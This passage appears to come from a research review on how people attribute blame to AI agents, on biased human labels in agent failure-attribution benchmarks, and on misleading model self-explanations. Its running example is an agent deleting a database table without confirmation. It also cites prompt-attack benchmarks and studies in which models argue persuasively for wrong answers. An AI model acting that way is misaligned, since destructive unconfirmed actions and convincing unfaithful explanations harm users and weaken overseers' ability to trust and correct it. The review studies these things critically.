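Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so they could rate the new part without lowering Henry's rating. The effect looks even bigger if we convert the average ratings into shares of the total. Henry's share falls from 39% to 15%, partly because his rating fell and partly because the AI is now counted twice.

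So the level of detail in a log or incident report can affect what an overseer identifies as the cause. Suppose one team's log records that "the agent" deleted the table, while another team's log of the same deletion lists a model that wrote a plan, a program that ran the commands and a permission check that let them through. If the result carries over, annotators reading the second log will give less weight to the line in the ticket, although the line's contribution to the deletion is the same. Asking them to divide 100% among the items would make the difference larger. Both logs are accurate, so a label that depends on which one the annotator saw partly reflects how the log was written.

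The two formal models make different predictions about the effect of splitting a system into parts. In the necessity-sufficiency model, Henry's score depends on how likely the rest of the chain is to complete the hack, and splitting the AI doesn't change that likelihood. In the effect size model, people imagine an alternative by deciding separately for each factor whether to keep what actually happened. Splitting the AI gives them more ways to imagine it behaving differently, so Henry's score falls.

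For example, suppose users make such a request half the time and the AI has a 1% chance of responding with a hack. With *s* at 0.73, the request scores 0.52. Splitting the AI into two parts, each with a 10% chance of going along with the plan, lowers the score to 0.39. If the AI instead had a 50% chance of doing what the user wanted, splitting it would lower the score only from 0.68 to 0.66. These figures are invented, but the pattern matches the study, in which splitting the AI mattered when it came up with the hack itself but not when Henry ordered it.

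Carro and Lagnado propose instead that people spread responsibility over more parties. They compare the result to cases where several people each do enough on their own to cause an outcome, which makes each seem less responsible. The comparison is loose because the hack needed both the plan and the tool.

The way the new story is written may also explain the result. It gives more detail about how the AI works, and it moves the statement that Henry never asked for a crime to the end, where readers may remember it better. A fair test would describe the AI as a single system, but at the same length. It would also help to split the human side, for instance into an employee who wrote the request and a manager who approved it, to see whether the AI's rating then falls.

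### Wording and apparent minds

Smaller changes in description have had weaker effects. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) gave 122 students a story about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose advice put people in hospital. One version made the AI the subject of active sentences, saying for example that it "made an error". The other presented it as a product its company designed.

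The students' average rating of the AI's responsibility was almost identical in the two versions (49.9 and 49.1). Wording did have an effect in a statistical model that included each student's experience with AI, but only less experienced students held the AI more responsible when the story presented it as an agent. In the same model, this wording reduced the company's responsibility, although the company's raw average was slightly higher with it. This is weak evidence that wording alone matters much, and people who oversee AI systems for a living are probably more like the experienced students.

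*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) used less subtle descriptions. One experiment described an AI that showed violent videos to small children either as just an algorithm or as "Tony", a fun-loving guitar player who could make intentional decisions. The 101 participants divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI and four human parties. They assigned 10.2% to Tony and 5.8% to the plain algorithm, while the company's share was 23.2% when the AI was Tony and 29.5% when it was the algorithm. Both differences only just reached significance in one-sided tests.

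In another of Joo's experiments, participants rated each party's blame separately on a seven-point scale. A humanlike description again raised the AI's rating, but the company's rating didn't fall. Describing an AI as humanlike may reduce blame for the company mainly when people have to divide a fixed number of points among the parties.

Information about how a system reached its answer can instead reduce the blame placed on it. Ethical Psychology (2025) summarizes research in which an app wrongly classified a poisonous mushroom as edible and someone ate it. People blamed the AI less when the app explained its classifications. A follow-up study linked blame to how far people thought each party could and should have prevented the poisoning. The explanations may have made the user seem better able to spot the mistake. If explanations also affect causal judgments, showing annotators a model's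 explanation could change which cause they choose, even if the explanation is inaccurate.

### When "the AI" isn't an available answer

The rating format strongly affects how much of an outcome people attribute to an AI. In Joo's first set of real-life scenarios, participants could also assign shares of responsibility to the programmer, the company and the government, and they gave the AI less than a tenth on average. Carro and Lagnado's participants rated the AI separately, often near 80 out of 100. The stories and questions differ too much for a direct comparison, but an annotation team that switched from separate ratings to shares could see a similar drop.

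*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how people divide fault when they can't assign any to the AI. The study asked 199 people in the US to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm. In one case, which closely resembles the database incident, an AI system deletes a business's data without checking with anyone. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself, then divided it again after learning that the law doesn't let an AI bear fault.

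About 36% of the participants gave the AI some fault in at least one of their two cases. One gave the AI 65% of the fault for the lost data and the company none, reasoning that the company hadn't taken part in the deletion. Another gave the AI 35% but pointed out that the AI could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it. How much participants blamed the AI was at most weakly related to how humanlike they thought everyday AI systems were.

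In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, leaving the AI out moved at least some of its share to the user or the victim, not just to the company that deployed it. Much of this was simple rescaling, since the other three parties' shares must all grow a little if they keep their proportions. But in 26 of the 95 judgments where rescaling was possible, the user or the victim gained more than rescaling would give them. One participant had assigned 40% to the company, 35% to the user, 10% to the victim and 15% to the AI. Without the AI, the company's share fell to 30%, while the user's rose to 45% and the victim's to 25%.

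No comparison group answered twice with the AI still on the list, so some of these changes may just be people reconsidering. The judgments were also about legal fault, and participants made them after a short training on the concept, which included asking whether the harm would have happened without each party's conduct. Their answers therefore mix causation with carelessness and foreseeability.

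Still, the results suggest that if a labelling form didn't list the agent, some annotators who would have chosen it would probably put part of the blame on the customer who wrote the ticket.

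## Human labels used as the correct explanation

Researchers often use annotators' labels as an answer key for testing methods that explain AI behavior, so a labelling form can affect those tests as well as the judgment of a single incident. If annotators select causes the way participants in the experiments did, the key will favor abnormal factors over ordinary ones. The main datasets were built without a test for this bias.

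### How people make the labels

In many older datasets, people highlighted text. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) puts seven such datasets into a common format. The tasks include judging film reviews, checking claims against source texts and working out what a medical trial found. For each task, people marked passages that support the right answer. On some of ERASER's measures, a method scores better the more its chosen passages overlap with the ones people marked.

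For *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) had three crowd workers classify each of 20,148 social media posts as hateful, offensive or normal. When at least two of the three chose hateful or offensive, two or three workers highlighted the words that could justify that choice. They highlighted an average of about 5.5 words per post, while the average post in the dataset has 23 words. The researchers averaged the highlights, converted them into a weight for each word, and called these weights the "ground truth attention".

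Researchers still use HateXplain this way. *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026) describes the dataset as including the "ground truth of explainability". But some of the classifications that the highlights justify may be wrong. For *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two researchers reviewed 597 test posts that a new model had classified differently from the crowd workers and found problems with the workers' label in 335.

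Other datasets contain reasons that people wrote in their own words. Annotators for one of them, e-SNLI, explained why one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In an example from *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (Tan, 2021), the annotator had to explain why a sentence about men in green hats who appear to be at a gay pride festival implies that men are attending a festival. The annotator wrote "The men are attending the festival", which only repeats the conclusion.

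In many newer benchmarks, annotators use a log to pick the cause of an AI agent's failure at a task. For the Who&When dataset, described in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), three experts labelled 184 failures by teams of language-model agents. They named the agent most responsible and the step where it went wrong, and wrote down why. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, and the three discussed those until everyone was persuaded. For *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 22 graduate students did similar labelling on longer runs. After quality checks, 1,140 labelled failures remained, with an average of 156 steps.

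Papers from 2026 produced their labels in different ways. Annotators for *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) discussed uncertain cases until they agreed, while *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) kept a label if two of three annotators chose it. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) had people code failures by source, type and stage. In *ReCast* (2026), three language models voted on the step that caused each failure, and people decided only when there was no majority. The models alone set 1,112 of the 1,496 labels.

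### Whose reasons a label records

HateXplain's workers highlighted words to justify a human classification, so their highlights don't record why a model classified a post the same way. Suppose a model correctly classifies a post as hateful, but only because the post names a religious group. A faithful explanation would highlight the group's name. If the workers had highlighted the insult next to it, that explanation would score lower even though it correctly identifies the model's reason.

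The highlights may not even show why the worker chose the label. Mathew and colleagues couldn't always get the original annotator to do the highlighting, so some workers justified someone else's decision. People are also poor at reporting their own reasons. Tan cites research in which people used legitimate information to justify admissions decisions they had based on race. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) mentions experiments in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly switched.

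Labels of agent failures come closer to recording why the model acted as it did, since annotators read what the agents did. Who&When defines the decisive error as the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, so the decisive error is causally relevant by definition. But the experts worked from logs and had to imagine the correction. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) objects that nobody reading a finished transcript can tell a cause of failure from something that merely accompanied it. The paper calls for researchers to rerun the agent with the suspected cause changed.

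Jacovi and Goldberg's argument against using human labels to measure faithfulness is strongest when the model makes a mistake. They want explanations of wrong answers as much as of right ones, but human labels reflect what a model *should* do. For a post that annotators called normal, HateXplain's "ground truth" gives every word the same weight. If a model wrongly flags that post because of one word, a correct explanation would single out that word and so would not match the ground truth.

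The usual reply, which DeYoung and colleagues make themselves, is that human labels measure plausibility and that this is worth measuring too. They say that agreement with human highlights doesn't establish whether a model relied on the highlighted words, and they test that separately by removing words from the input. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, also treats plausibility, faithfulness and usefulness as separate qualities that each need their own evaluation.

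*Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2025) compares several kinds of explanation for the diagnosis codes that models assign to medical records. Explanations from the coding models overlapped very little with those from human experts, while explanations from Gemini 2 Flash, a general-purpose language model, overlapped the most. This overlap is an informative measure of plausibility, but it would be absurd to use it to measure faithfulness, because Gemini 2 Flash would get the best score despite having no part in choosing the codes.

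Overlap has weaknesses even as a measure of plausibility. The passages marked in ERASER are generally enough to support an answer, but people didn't always mark all the evidence, so a method can lose points for choosing a different passage that is just as good. DeYoung and colleagues collected fuller annotations for some of the data to reduce this problem. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that plausibility depends on the reader. Technical terms in a medical explanation may impress a layperson even when a doctor can see that the explanation is wrong.

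### Where selection enters

Annotators can choose only from the causes a task offers. Someone highlighting a post can mark a word but not the model's general tendency to react to that word. Some tasks restrict the choice further, as in e-SNLI, where annotators could highlight words only in the second sentence of a pair when the two sentences neither agreed nor conflicted.

In the invented database incident, the labeling rules for agent failures can determine which cause is accepted as correct. Who&When's format requires an annotator to name an agent and one of its steps. The customer who wrote the ticket isn't an agent, so the annotator would have to choose the coding agent, probably at the step where it deleted the table. Under LongRCA Bench's rule for instructions passed between agents, the label goes to the instruction if it already contains the decisive error and the recipient carries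 it out unchanged. Annotators who applied that rule to the ticket might choose the line about "stale" records. Neither format has a place to record the agent's habit of skipping confirmation, even when the label points to the delete command.

Both benchmarks also tell annotators to name the *earliest* decisive error, whereas Reuter and colleagues' participants often named the later of two events as the cause. Written rules may reduce some of people's usual tendencies when choosing a cause. But annotators still have to decide what counts as an error, and they may not see a habit that breaks no rule as an error.

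Annotators' knowledge of base rates also affects their labels. Who&When and LongRCA Bench contain only failures, so annotators don't see how often the same behavior occurs in successful runs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that in another collection of agent failures, failures to verify results "appear frequently even in successful runs". An annotator who saw only the failures could easily mistake such a lapse for the cause. Annotators may also overlook a behavior that does cause failures if it appears in every log.

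Pakhomov and Nijkamp found a related problem in ActBench, a set of attacks on AI agents. Among the tasks they could classify, 84.9% of successful attacks reached the agent through a response from an outside service, but 84.6% of all those tasks used that route. The first figure alone makes such responses look especially dangerous. After adjusting for the type of attack and the behavior it aimed at, they couldn't detect any difference between routes. Software rules assigned these labels, so human selection didn't produce the pattern, but people who count causes only among failures could be misled in the same way.

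Projects also differ in how they ask people "why." Tan compares two projects on film reviews. One asked for the most important words that would tell someone to see the film, and the other asked for all the words that reflect the reviewer's sentiment, so only the first required people to choose among the relevant words. Tan says it is unclear how such differences affect the labels.

Finally, many tasks allow only one cause. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed that limit. Three experts each read 289 logs of failed runs and marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. Of the steps that anyone marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three experts, and 56.1% were marked by only one. The paper attributes the disagreement to different ideas of what the agents should have done. For example, one analyst may expect the agents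 to search the web first, while another thinks it is fine to start by writing code.

This is some evidence that prescriptive norms affect failure labels, although In and colleagues didn't vary the norms experimentally. It resembles the finding that people with opposing views on abortion also disagree about what a doctor caused, except that here the disagreement is about what counts as good engineering.

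### When annotators share a bias

In a hypothetical example, an agent fails 100 times, and each failure requires both a rare trigger and a standing habit. In 60 failures, the trigger matters more, meaning that removing it would prevent more later failures than removing the habit. In the other 40, the habit matters more. Annotators name the trigger as the cause 90% of the time in both groups.

An explanation method that is always right names the trigger in the first 60 cases, matching the label in 54, and the habit in the other 40, matching in only 4. It therefore matches 58 labels in total. A method that always names the trigger matches 90 labels, although it is right in only 60 cases.

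Adding annotators makes this worse. If five people label each failure independently, a majority names the trigger about 99% of the time.

| Answer key | Method that is always right | Method that always names the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| What actually matters most | 100% | 60% |
| One annotator's labels | 58% | 90% |
| Majority vote of five annotators | 60% | 99% |

The two methods give the same answer whenever the trigger matters most, so only the other 40 cases can distinguish them. The worse method scores higher if annotators wrongly name the trigger in more than half of those cases, so their error rate there can be well below 90%.

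A careful researcher might notice the problem by using Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds chance. In the example, two annotators agree on 82% of failures, but kappa is zero because two people who each named the trigger 90% of the time without reading the logs would agree just as often.

Kappa helps here only because the annotators' exceptions are random. Suppose instead that 90 of the logs contain a striking line, 54 from the first group and 36 from the second, and that every annotator names the line when there is one and the habit otherwise. The annotators then agree perfectly and kappa is 1, but the method that is always right still matches only 58 labels. Abnormal inflation would produce this sort of pattern, because they would all be reacting to the same unusual feature.

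Reviewers who see one plausible cause may accept it without thinking of another, and it is hard to tell from published agreement figures whether this happens. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) examines how AI agents diagnose faults in computer systems. One person drafted each annotation with the help of software, and two reviewers independently accepted or rejected it. For diagrams of how faults had spread, the reviewers agreed on 97.4% of decisions, but kappa, which adjusts for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.59 because each accepted nearly 97% of the drafts. Neither figure shows whether the reviewers considered other causes.

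LongRCA Bench provides a real counterpart to the method that always names the trigger. A rule that always names the role most often responsible in each data source got 40.3% of the responsible roles right. Five existing methods that read the logs, all using the same language model, scored between 19.0% and 27.5%, and the paper's new method scored 51.1%. The labels may still be accurate, since some roles may cause more failures than others. The rule also had an advantage because it used frequencies from the test data. Even so, the result shows that a method can do fairly well on this measure without explaining anything.

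### Disagreement needs different remedies

Annotators often disagree, but they can still share a bias if they all neglect the same kind of cause. When two of the LongRCA Bench students labelled the same failure, they named the same role 66.1% of the time and the same step 40.3% of the time. In 38.1% of these comparisons, their chosen steps were more than 20 apart. For *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, kappa was initially only 0.3 to 0.4. Yet two students who picked different steps may both have overlooked a cause that isn't a single step, such as a habit that runs through the whole log.

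Some of the disagreement is error. Tan points out that explaining something takes more understanding than predicting it. Most drivers can predict that a car will start when they turn the key, but few can explain in detail why. If annotators make independent errors and are right more often than not, a majority vote is more accurate than a single annotator. When five annotators are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time. But voting increases error if a shared bias makes each of them wrong 60% of the time, because the majority is then wrong 68% of the time.

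Other disagreement comes from reasonable differences in values or expertise. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend accepting several valid explanations for ambiguous or subjective tasks instead of just one. In and colleagues apply a version of this by keeping every step that any expert marked and ranking the steps by how many experts marked them.

Keeping every label would also preserve some evidence that a majority vote discards. In the invented example, at least one of five annotators names the habit in 41% of failures, while a majority does so in about 1%. But In et al. suggest giving lower priority to fixing steps that few experts marked. If annotators share a bias against naming habits, the most useful label could get the lowest priority.

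Higher agreement after discussion also doesn't show that labels are correct. Two annotators for *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) sorted the results of an explanation method into categories. At first they agreed on 71.4% of cases from one dataset and 50.0% from another. After they discussed what the categories meant, they agreed on 88.2%. Clearer definitions probably account for much of the increase, but discussion can also spread a mistaken view, which would raise agreement too.

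To reduce a shared bias, a team has to change something for all its annotators. It could show them successful runs alongside failures, tell them how often each factor occurs, and have them rate the trigger and the habit separately. These changes follow from the psychology, but none of the benchmark studies tested whether they work. To measure how wrong its annotators were, the team would need to check a sample of labels by removing the supposed cause and running the agent again.

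### The case for selecting as people do

Miller would object that explanations should be selective, since people expect to hear only one or two causes. On this view, labels that record which causes people select are a reasonable guide to what an AI system should tell its users, and removing that selection would remove what makes the labels valuable.

*Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) built and tested a system that used people's judgments of relevance to decide which parts of an AI explanation to emphasize. An AI system classified film reviews as positive or negative, and a standard method called LIME highlighted the ten words that seemed to influence each classification most. People looked at ten sample reviews and marked the words they considered relevant. A small second model, trained on their answers, predicted which words people would find relevant in new reviews.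 The system then grayed out any highlighted words not predicted to be relevant, so users could still see them but would focus on them less.

In the first study, 118 participants judged 20 reviews with the AI's help. Some saw ordinary highlights, while others first gave their own input and saw highlights filtered to match it. The filtering didn't significantly change how accurate participants were or how often they followed the AI when it was wrong. Those who saw filtered highlights found the AI more useful and felt they understood it better, but also found the task more mentally demanding.

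The second study had 161 participants and used a filter based on majority votes from participants in the first. With randomly chosen reviews, the filter raised accuracy from 74.6% to 81.8%. When the AI was wrong, participants followed it 31.5% of the time instead of 44.4%. They again felt they understood the AI better but, unlike in the first study, did not find it more useful, so the increase in perceived usefulness in the first study may have come from having a say. With the same 20 reviews as in the first study, the filter again had no significant effect on accuracy.

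The improvement with random reviews is substantial, but users would gain less in practice because the AI was wrong on half of the reviews in the study and only about 15% in ordinary testing. If participants behaved the same way with the ordinary mix, their accuracy would rise from about 88% to 91%.

The filter improved people's decisions even though it contained information only about film reviews, not about the AI. When the AI was wrong, filtering raised the share of highlighted words that pointed to the right answer from 35.9% to 43.5%, which probably helped people notice the mistake. Filtering works when people already know what good evidence looks like, but it would help less if an overseer were trying to discover that a model relies on something nobody would expect.

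Jacovi and Goldberg had warned against treating results like these as evidence of faithfulness. They imagined a system that highlights random content words when it is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The highlights would help users make better decisions, even though they had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. The filter in *Selective Explanations* is less extreme, because it starts from LIME's estimate of what influenced the AI. But it grayed out words people wouldn't expect to matter, such as "this" and "to", even though LIME had identified them as influential. Participants felt they understood the AI better when such words were played down.

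Lai and colleagues recognise this tension and suggest keeping the full explanation visible where faithfulness is critical, such as in debugging. They also propose selecting features to suit the user's goal. Someone who wants to change a loan decision needs to know which factors they can change. An engineer looking for faults needs to see the abnormal ones, so the system should learn which features the engineer thinks a model should *not* use and highlight those. Human labels would then be useful for finding where the model departs from human reasoning. Lai and colleagues tested only selection for relevance, so it is unknown how well the other kinds of selection would work.

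Later researchers have tried to combine selection with faithfulness. Sun's thesis includes two techniques for writing explanations meant to be faithful to the model, concise, and helpful. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that people can't safely act on an unfaithful explanation. They propose using language models to put faithful but technical explanations into plain words, then checking the results because the models may leave out causes or invent them.

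If researchers first establish which factors made a difference, human labels can help decide which of them to show, but the labels have to fit the purpose. Suppose tests confirmed that the database incident required both the line in the ticket and the agent's habit. A filter trained on labels from annotators who usually name the trigger would gray out the habit, while one trained on labels from engineers who had marked what an agent should never do would probably keep it.

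## Human ratings of models' explanations of themselves

Annotators choose or write an explanation, while raters judge one that already exists, often one that a model wrote about itself. Causal selection could lead raters to prefer an explanation that names the cause they would have named. Raters may also draw conclusions from which cause the model named and which it left out. Psychologists have tested this second effect directly, but only with explanations that seemed to come from people.

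### What people infer from "because"

*Inference From Explanation* (Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg) describes a student, Suzy, who must pass both anatomy and physiology to get into medical school. Her flatmate knows that she is good at one subject and bad at the other, but has forgotten which. Suzy says she got in because she passed anatomy. The natural guess is that anatomy was her weak subject. People usually explain an outcome that needs two events by naming the unlikely one, so a listener can infer how likely the named event was.

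Their first experiment tested whether people do this. The 154 participants saw either colliding balls that had to get past blockers or the office with the motion detector. In the ball scenario, one of the two balls was much less likely to get through. In the office scenario, the boss had told one of the two employees to stay away. Participants first chose an explanation themselves. When the outcome needed both events, 89% named the abnormal one, compared with 32% when either event was enough.

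Participants then saw a scene that didn't show which event was abnormal. They learned that Ben, who had watched everything, had given an explanation, such as that the detector went off because Billy entered the office. They rated how sure they were that the event Ben named was the abnormal one, from 0 (certainly not) to 100 (certainly). The average was 84.6 when the outcome needed both events and 41.4 when either was enough. Results were similar whether the abnormal event was a rare event or a forbidden act.

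Another experiment reversed the task. Its 143 participants knew which event was abnormal but couldn't see whether the outcome needed both events. On a scale where 100 meant they were sure it did, their ratings averaged 74.1 when Ben named the abnormal event and 27.3 when he named the normal one.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, predicts the first of these averages well. When these participants chose explanations themselves, they named the abnormal event 87% of the time if the outcome needed both events and 33% of the time if either was enough. A listener who starts out undecided should therefore put the chance that both were needed at 0.87 / (0.87 + 0.33), or 72.5%, after hearing the abnormal event named. After hearing the normal event named, the chance should be 0.13 / (0.13 + 0.67), or about 16%, so participants were less confident than they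 could have been. The 27.5% that Kirfel and colleagues give for this case, which would match the participants almost exactly, is the chance that either event was enough when Ben names the *abnormal* one.

People also interpreted Ben's words in light of what they would have said themselves. Among the 80 participants who had named the abnormal event when both events were needed and the normal one when either was enough, the average differed by 59 points depending on which event Ben named. Among the 44 who had named the abnormal event in both situations, it differed by only 31 points. The smaller difference makes sense because someone who would name the abnormal event either way learns little from hearing Ben name it.

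Between a quarter and a third of the people recruited failed checks on the instructions or the scenes, and the researchers excluded them. The results therefore describe people who understood the situation well, and a rater who has skimmed a log may not understand it as well.

### What a self-explanation may imply

If people interpret a model's explanation as they interpreted Ben's, they will draw conclusions from it that it doesn't state, some of which may be false. This is an inference, since the study presented Ben as another participant, not an AI.

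Suppose the agent in the invented database incident writes, "I deleted the table because the ticket asked me to clear stale records." A reader who knows that the deletion required both the line in the ticket and the missing confirmation should conclude, correctly, that such lines are unusual. The reader may then assume that deletions are about as rare as the line. If the line appears in a tenth of tickets and nothing else triggers deletions, this is roughly right, because 9% of tickets lead to one. But if ten different lines could each trigger a deletion, more than half of tickets would lead to one, and the reader would badly underestimate the risk of deletion.

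Now suppose the agent writes, "I deleted the table because I didn't ask for confirmation." This names the factor more useful for predicting the agent's behavior. But by the same reasoning, the reader should conclude that the agent normally asks, when in fact it skips confirmation 90% of the time. A reader who knew how common the line was but thought the agent skipped confirmation only 10% of the time would expect deletions on 1% of tickets instead of 9%.

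An explanation can name the right factor and still mislead people about how often the agent does what is being explained. An explanation such as "I usually run destructive commands without asking" avoids this problem by stating the frequency.

These inferences make sense only if the speaker knows what is usual. Ben had seen the whole scene, but an agent describing one session may have no record of its other sessions. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue more generally that language models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs, so their self-explanations are unlikely to come from real introspection. Readers could therefore be drawing firm conclusions from an uninformative choice of cause. They may also be warier of a model than of a person and infer less. Researchers could test how much readers infer by showing them one of the agent's sentences and asking how many of the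 next 100 tickets would lead to a deletion.

Kirfel and colleagues point out that listeners could learn just as much if everyone had the opposite preferences and named the normal event when an outcome needed both a normal and an abnormal one. The speaker and listener only need to share the same preferences. If a developer trained a model always to name its own standing habits, the explanations would be useful to readers who knew about the training, but others might mistake each habit for a one-off lapse.

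### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

Most studies of how people rate AI explanations test whether an explanation makes a wrong answer look right. In the three studies of this kind that Herrewijnen and colleagues cite, the researchers chose the answer and had a model argue for it. The resulting texts read like self-explanations but don't explain a choice the model made. The researchers also decided how many of the answers would be wrong, so we can't use these studies to estimate how often convincing explanations accompany wrong answers in ordinary use.

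Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, took 500 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and selected a "second-best" answer to each, only slightly worse than the right one. They told language models to convince an audience that this answer was correct. Crowd workers rated how convincing each answer was, with a score of 1, 3 or 5, before and after reading the explanation. The average score rose by 0.57 with GPT-4's explanations (from 2.96 to 3.53), 0.06 with Claude's and 0.10 with GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

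All three increases were statistically significant, but the scores also depended heavily on who gave them. Before reading any explanation, workers in GPT-3.5 Turbo's part of the study rated the wrong answers 3.74 on average, while those in GPT-4's part rated them 2.96, although the answers appear to have been the same. That gap is larger than the effect of any explanation. The workers also scored each answer both before and after reading an argument, so some may have raised their scores because they thought they were supposed to.

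*Arguments that Alter Minds* avoids this last problem by comparing separate sets of ratings. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) took 100 common-sense questions, half of them about social situations, and chose one right and one wrong answer to each. GPT-4o wrote an argument for and an argument against every answer. Five people rated how plausible each answer was when shown with the argument for it, five with the argument against it, and five with both. The researchers compared these 3,000 ratings with ratings of the same answers from an earlier study that showed no arguments. The scale ran from 1 (impossible) through 3 (plausible) to 5 (very likely).

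| Argument shown | Social questions: right answer | Social questions: wrong answer | Other questions: right answer | Other questions: wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11 | 2.34 | 4.35 | 2.41 |
| For the answer | 3.84 | 2.81 | 3.91 | 2.86 |
| Against the answer | 2.72 | 1.85 | 3.28 | 1.96 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 3.70 | 2.24 |

Supporting arguments raised the ratings of wrong answers by almost half a point, though their average stayed just below "plausible". The arguments also lowered the ratings of right answers. Together these changes shrank the gap between the two ratings by more than 40%.

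Palta and colleagues suggest that raters drew an inference from seeing an argument for an obvious answer. After reading GPT-4o's argument that it is plausible for people to listen to the radio in their bedrooms, they may have concluded that it is *only* plausible. Language models' ratings of the same answers did not drop in this way. If this account is right, raters treated the choice to say something as evidence, much as Ben's listeners did. A detailed defense of a correct self-explanation could then make people trust it less.

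*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) is the largest of the three rating studies, with 205 participants. Each participant saw 40 exam questions, each with an AI's answer and an explanation of that answer. Thirty of the answers were wrong. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what it was mainly based on. They named the explanation in about 65% of cases, both when the answer was right and when it was wrong.

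| What trust was based on | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Prior knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |

People who relied on the explanation trusted wrong answers about as much as right ones. Those who relied on their own knowledge trusted wrong answers almost as much as the first group did, but trusted right answers more. Fan and colleagues conclude that prior knowledge makes people more sensitive to errors, but the groups differed mainly in their trust of right answers. Participants also chose what to name as the basis of their trust, and someone who already knew an answer was probably more likely to name prior knowledge, so the comparison can't show that teaching people the subject would help them catch mistakes. The researchers had also removed the explanations that a language model judged least trustworthy, which left a more convincing set than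 users would normally see.

Explanations can also help people. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about how far one party should trust another. Their accuracy improved by about 29% and their confidence by about 25% when they had a language model's explanations. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that greater confidence isn't always misplaced. An explanation that makes people more willing to agree with the model will improve their accuracy if the model is usually right and reduce it if the model is usually wrong.

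The better test of an explanation is whether people who see it can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked people to judge whether a model's answer was correct without any way to check it. The model's reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, or an explanation written after the answer could each make wrong answers harder to detect. An explanation that gave both the merits and the faults of the answer produced the least false trust, and people who saw it remained good at detecting wrong answers.

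The ratings from *Arguments that Alter Minds* give less support for showing both sides. The gap between ratings of right and wrong answers was still smaller when raters saw both arguments than when they saw none. Those raters could already judge everyday questions well, so the arguments may mostly have added doubt. People who can't check an answer may benefit more from hearing its faults.

### Guessing what influenced the model

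These studies compared people's judgments with the right answer to a question. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) instead compared people's judgments with what influenced the model. It used reasoning texts, the step-by-step passages that some models write before answering, which people often read as the model's account of how it reached its answer.

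Two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, solved 15 simple maths problems. To test whether one sentence in a model's reasoning influenced a later one, the researchers deleted the earlier sentence, kept everything else the same and had the model write the later sentence again. If the meaning changed, they counted the deleted sentence as an influence. Each of the 80 participants, all with university degrees, then answered 50 questions. Each question showed a later sentence and four earlier ones, exactly one of which had influenced it. As a hint, participants also saw the beginning of what the model wrote when the influential sentence was missing.

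Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. The best participant got 48%. The most popular choice was right on 40% of the questions, and it was no more accurate on the 25 questions where at least half the participants agreed. Scores averaged 37.8% for DeepSeek-R1's texts and 20.9%, below chance, for Qwen3-32B's. Spending longer on a question made no detectable difference to accuracy.

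In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right choice of earlier sentence is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," though a reader might well choose the one that states the length of the sprints.

This example also shows a limit of the measurement. The problem itself gives the length of each sprint, so the model can still get the number after someone deletes the sentence that repeats it. The structure is disjunctive, meaning that either source is sufficient, so deleting one changes nothing. Readers who thought the model had used the repeated information may have been right in a sense that the test couldn't detect. A change in the next sentence also doesn't mean that the final answer would change. Even so, the participants' task was to predict the effect of a deletion, and they did barely better than chance.

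Abnormality might explain some of their mistakes. Phrases like "let me break this down" are routine in reasoning texts, so people could overlook them for the same reason they leave oxygen out of explanations of fires. But such phrases also contain no facts, and readers may expect a statement about sprints to depend on other statements about sprints. Levy and colleagues did not vary how routine the sentences were, so their results fit both explanations.

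The task also differs somewhat from causal selection, because only one of the four options made a difference and participants had to judge which sentence was causally relevant. In the database incident, both the line and the habit are relevant, so a rater who prefers one of them hasn't mistaken an irrelevant factor for a cause.

### Other reasons for raters' mistakes

Herrewijnen and colleagues attribute the plausibility of self-explanations partly to fluency, since developers optimize language models to write coherent and helpful text. The limited evidence is consistent with this. In the study by Ajwani and colleagues, GPT-4's explanations scored highest for fluency (4.85 out of 5) and factual correctness (4.68) and also raised the ratings of wrong answers most, but the study compared only three models, so this could be a coincidence. Fan and colleagues provide better evidence because they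 varied how explanations were written. Trust in wrong answers tended to be highest when the explanation sounded like a neutral expert. Ratings collected by Palta and colleagues suggest that length matters little.

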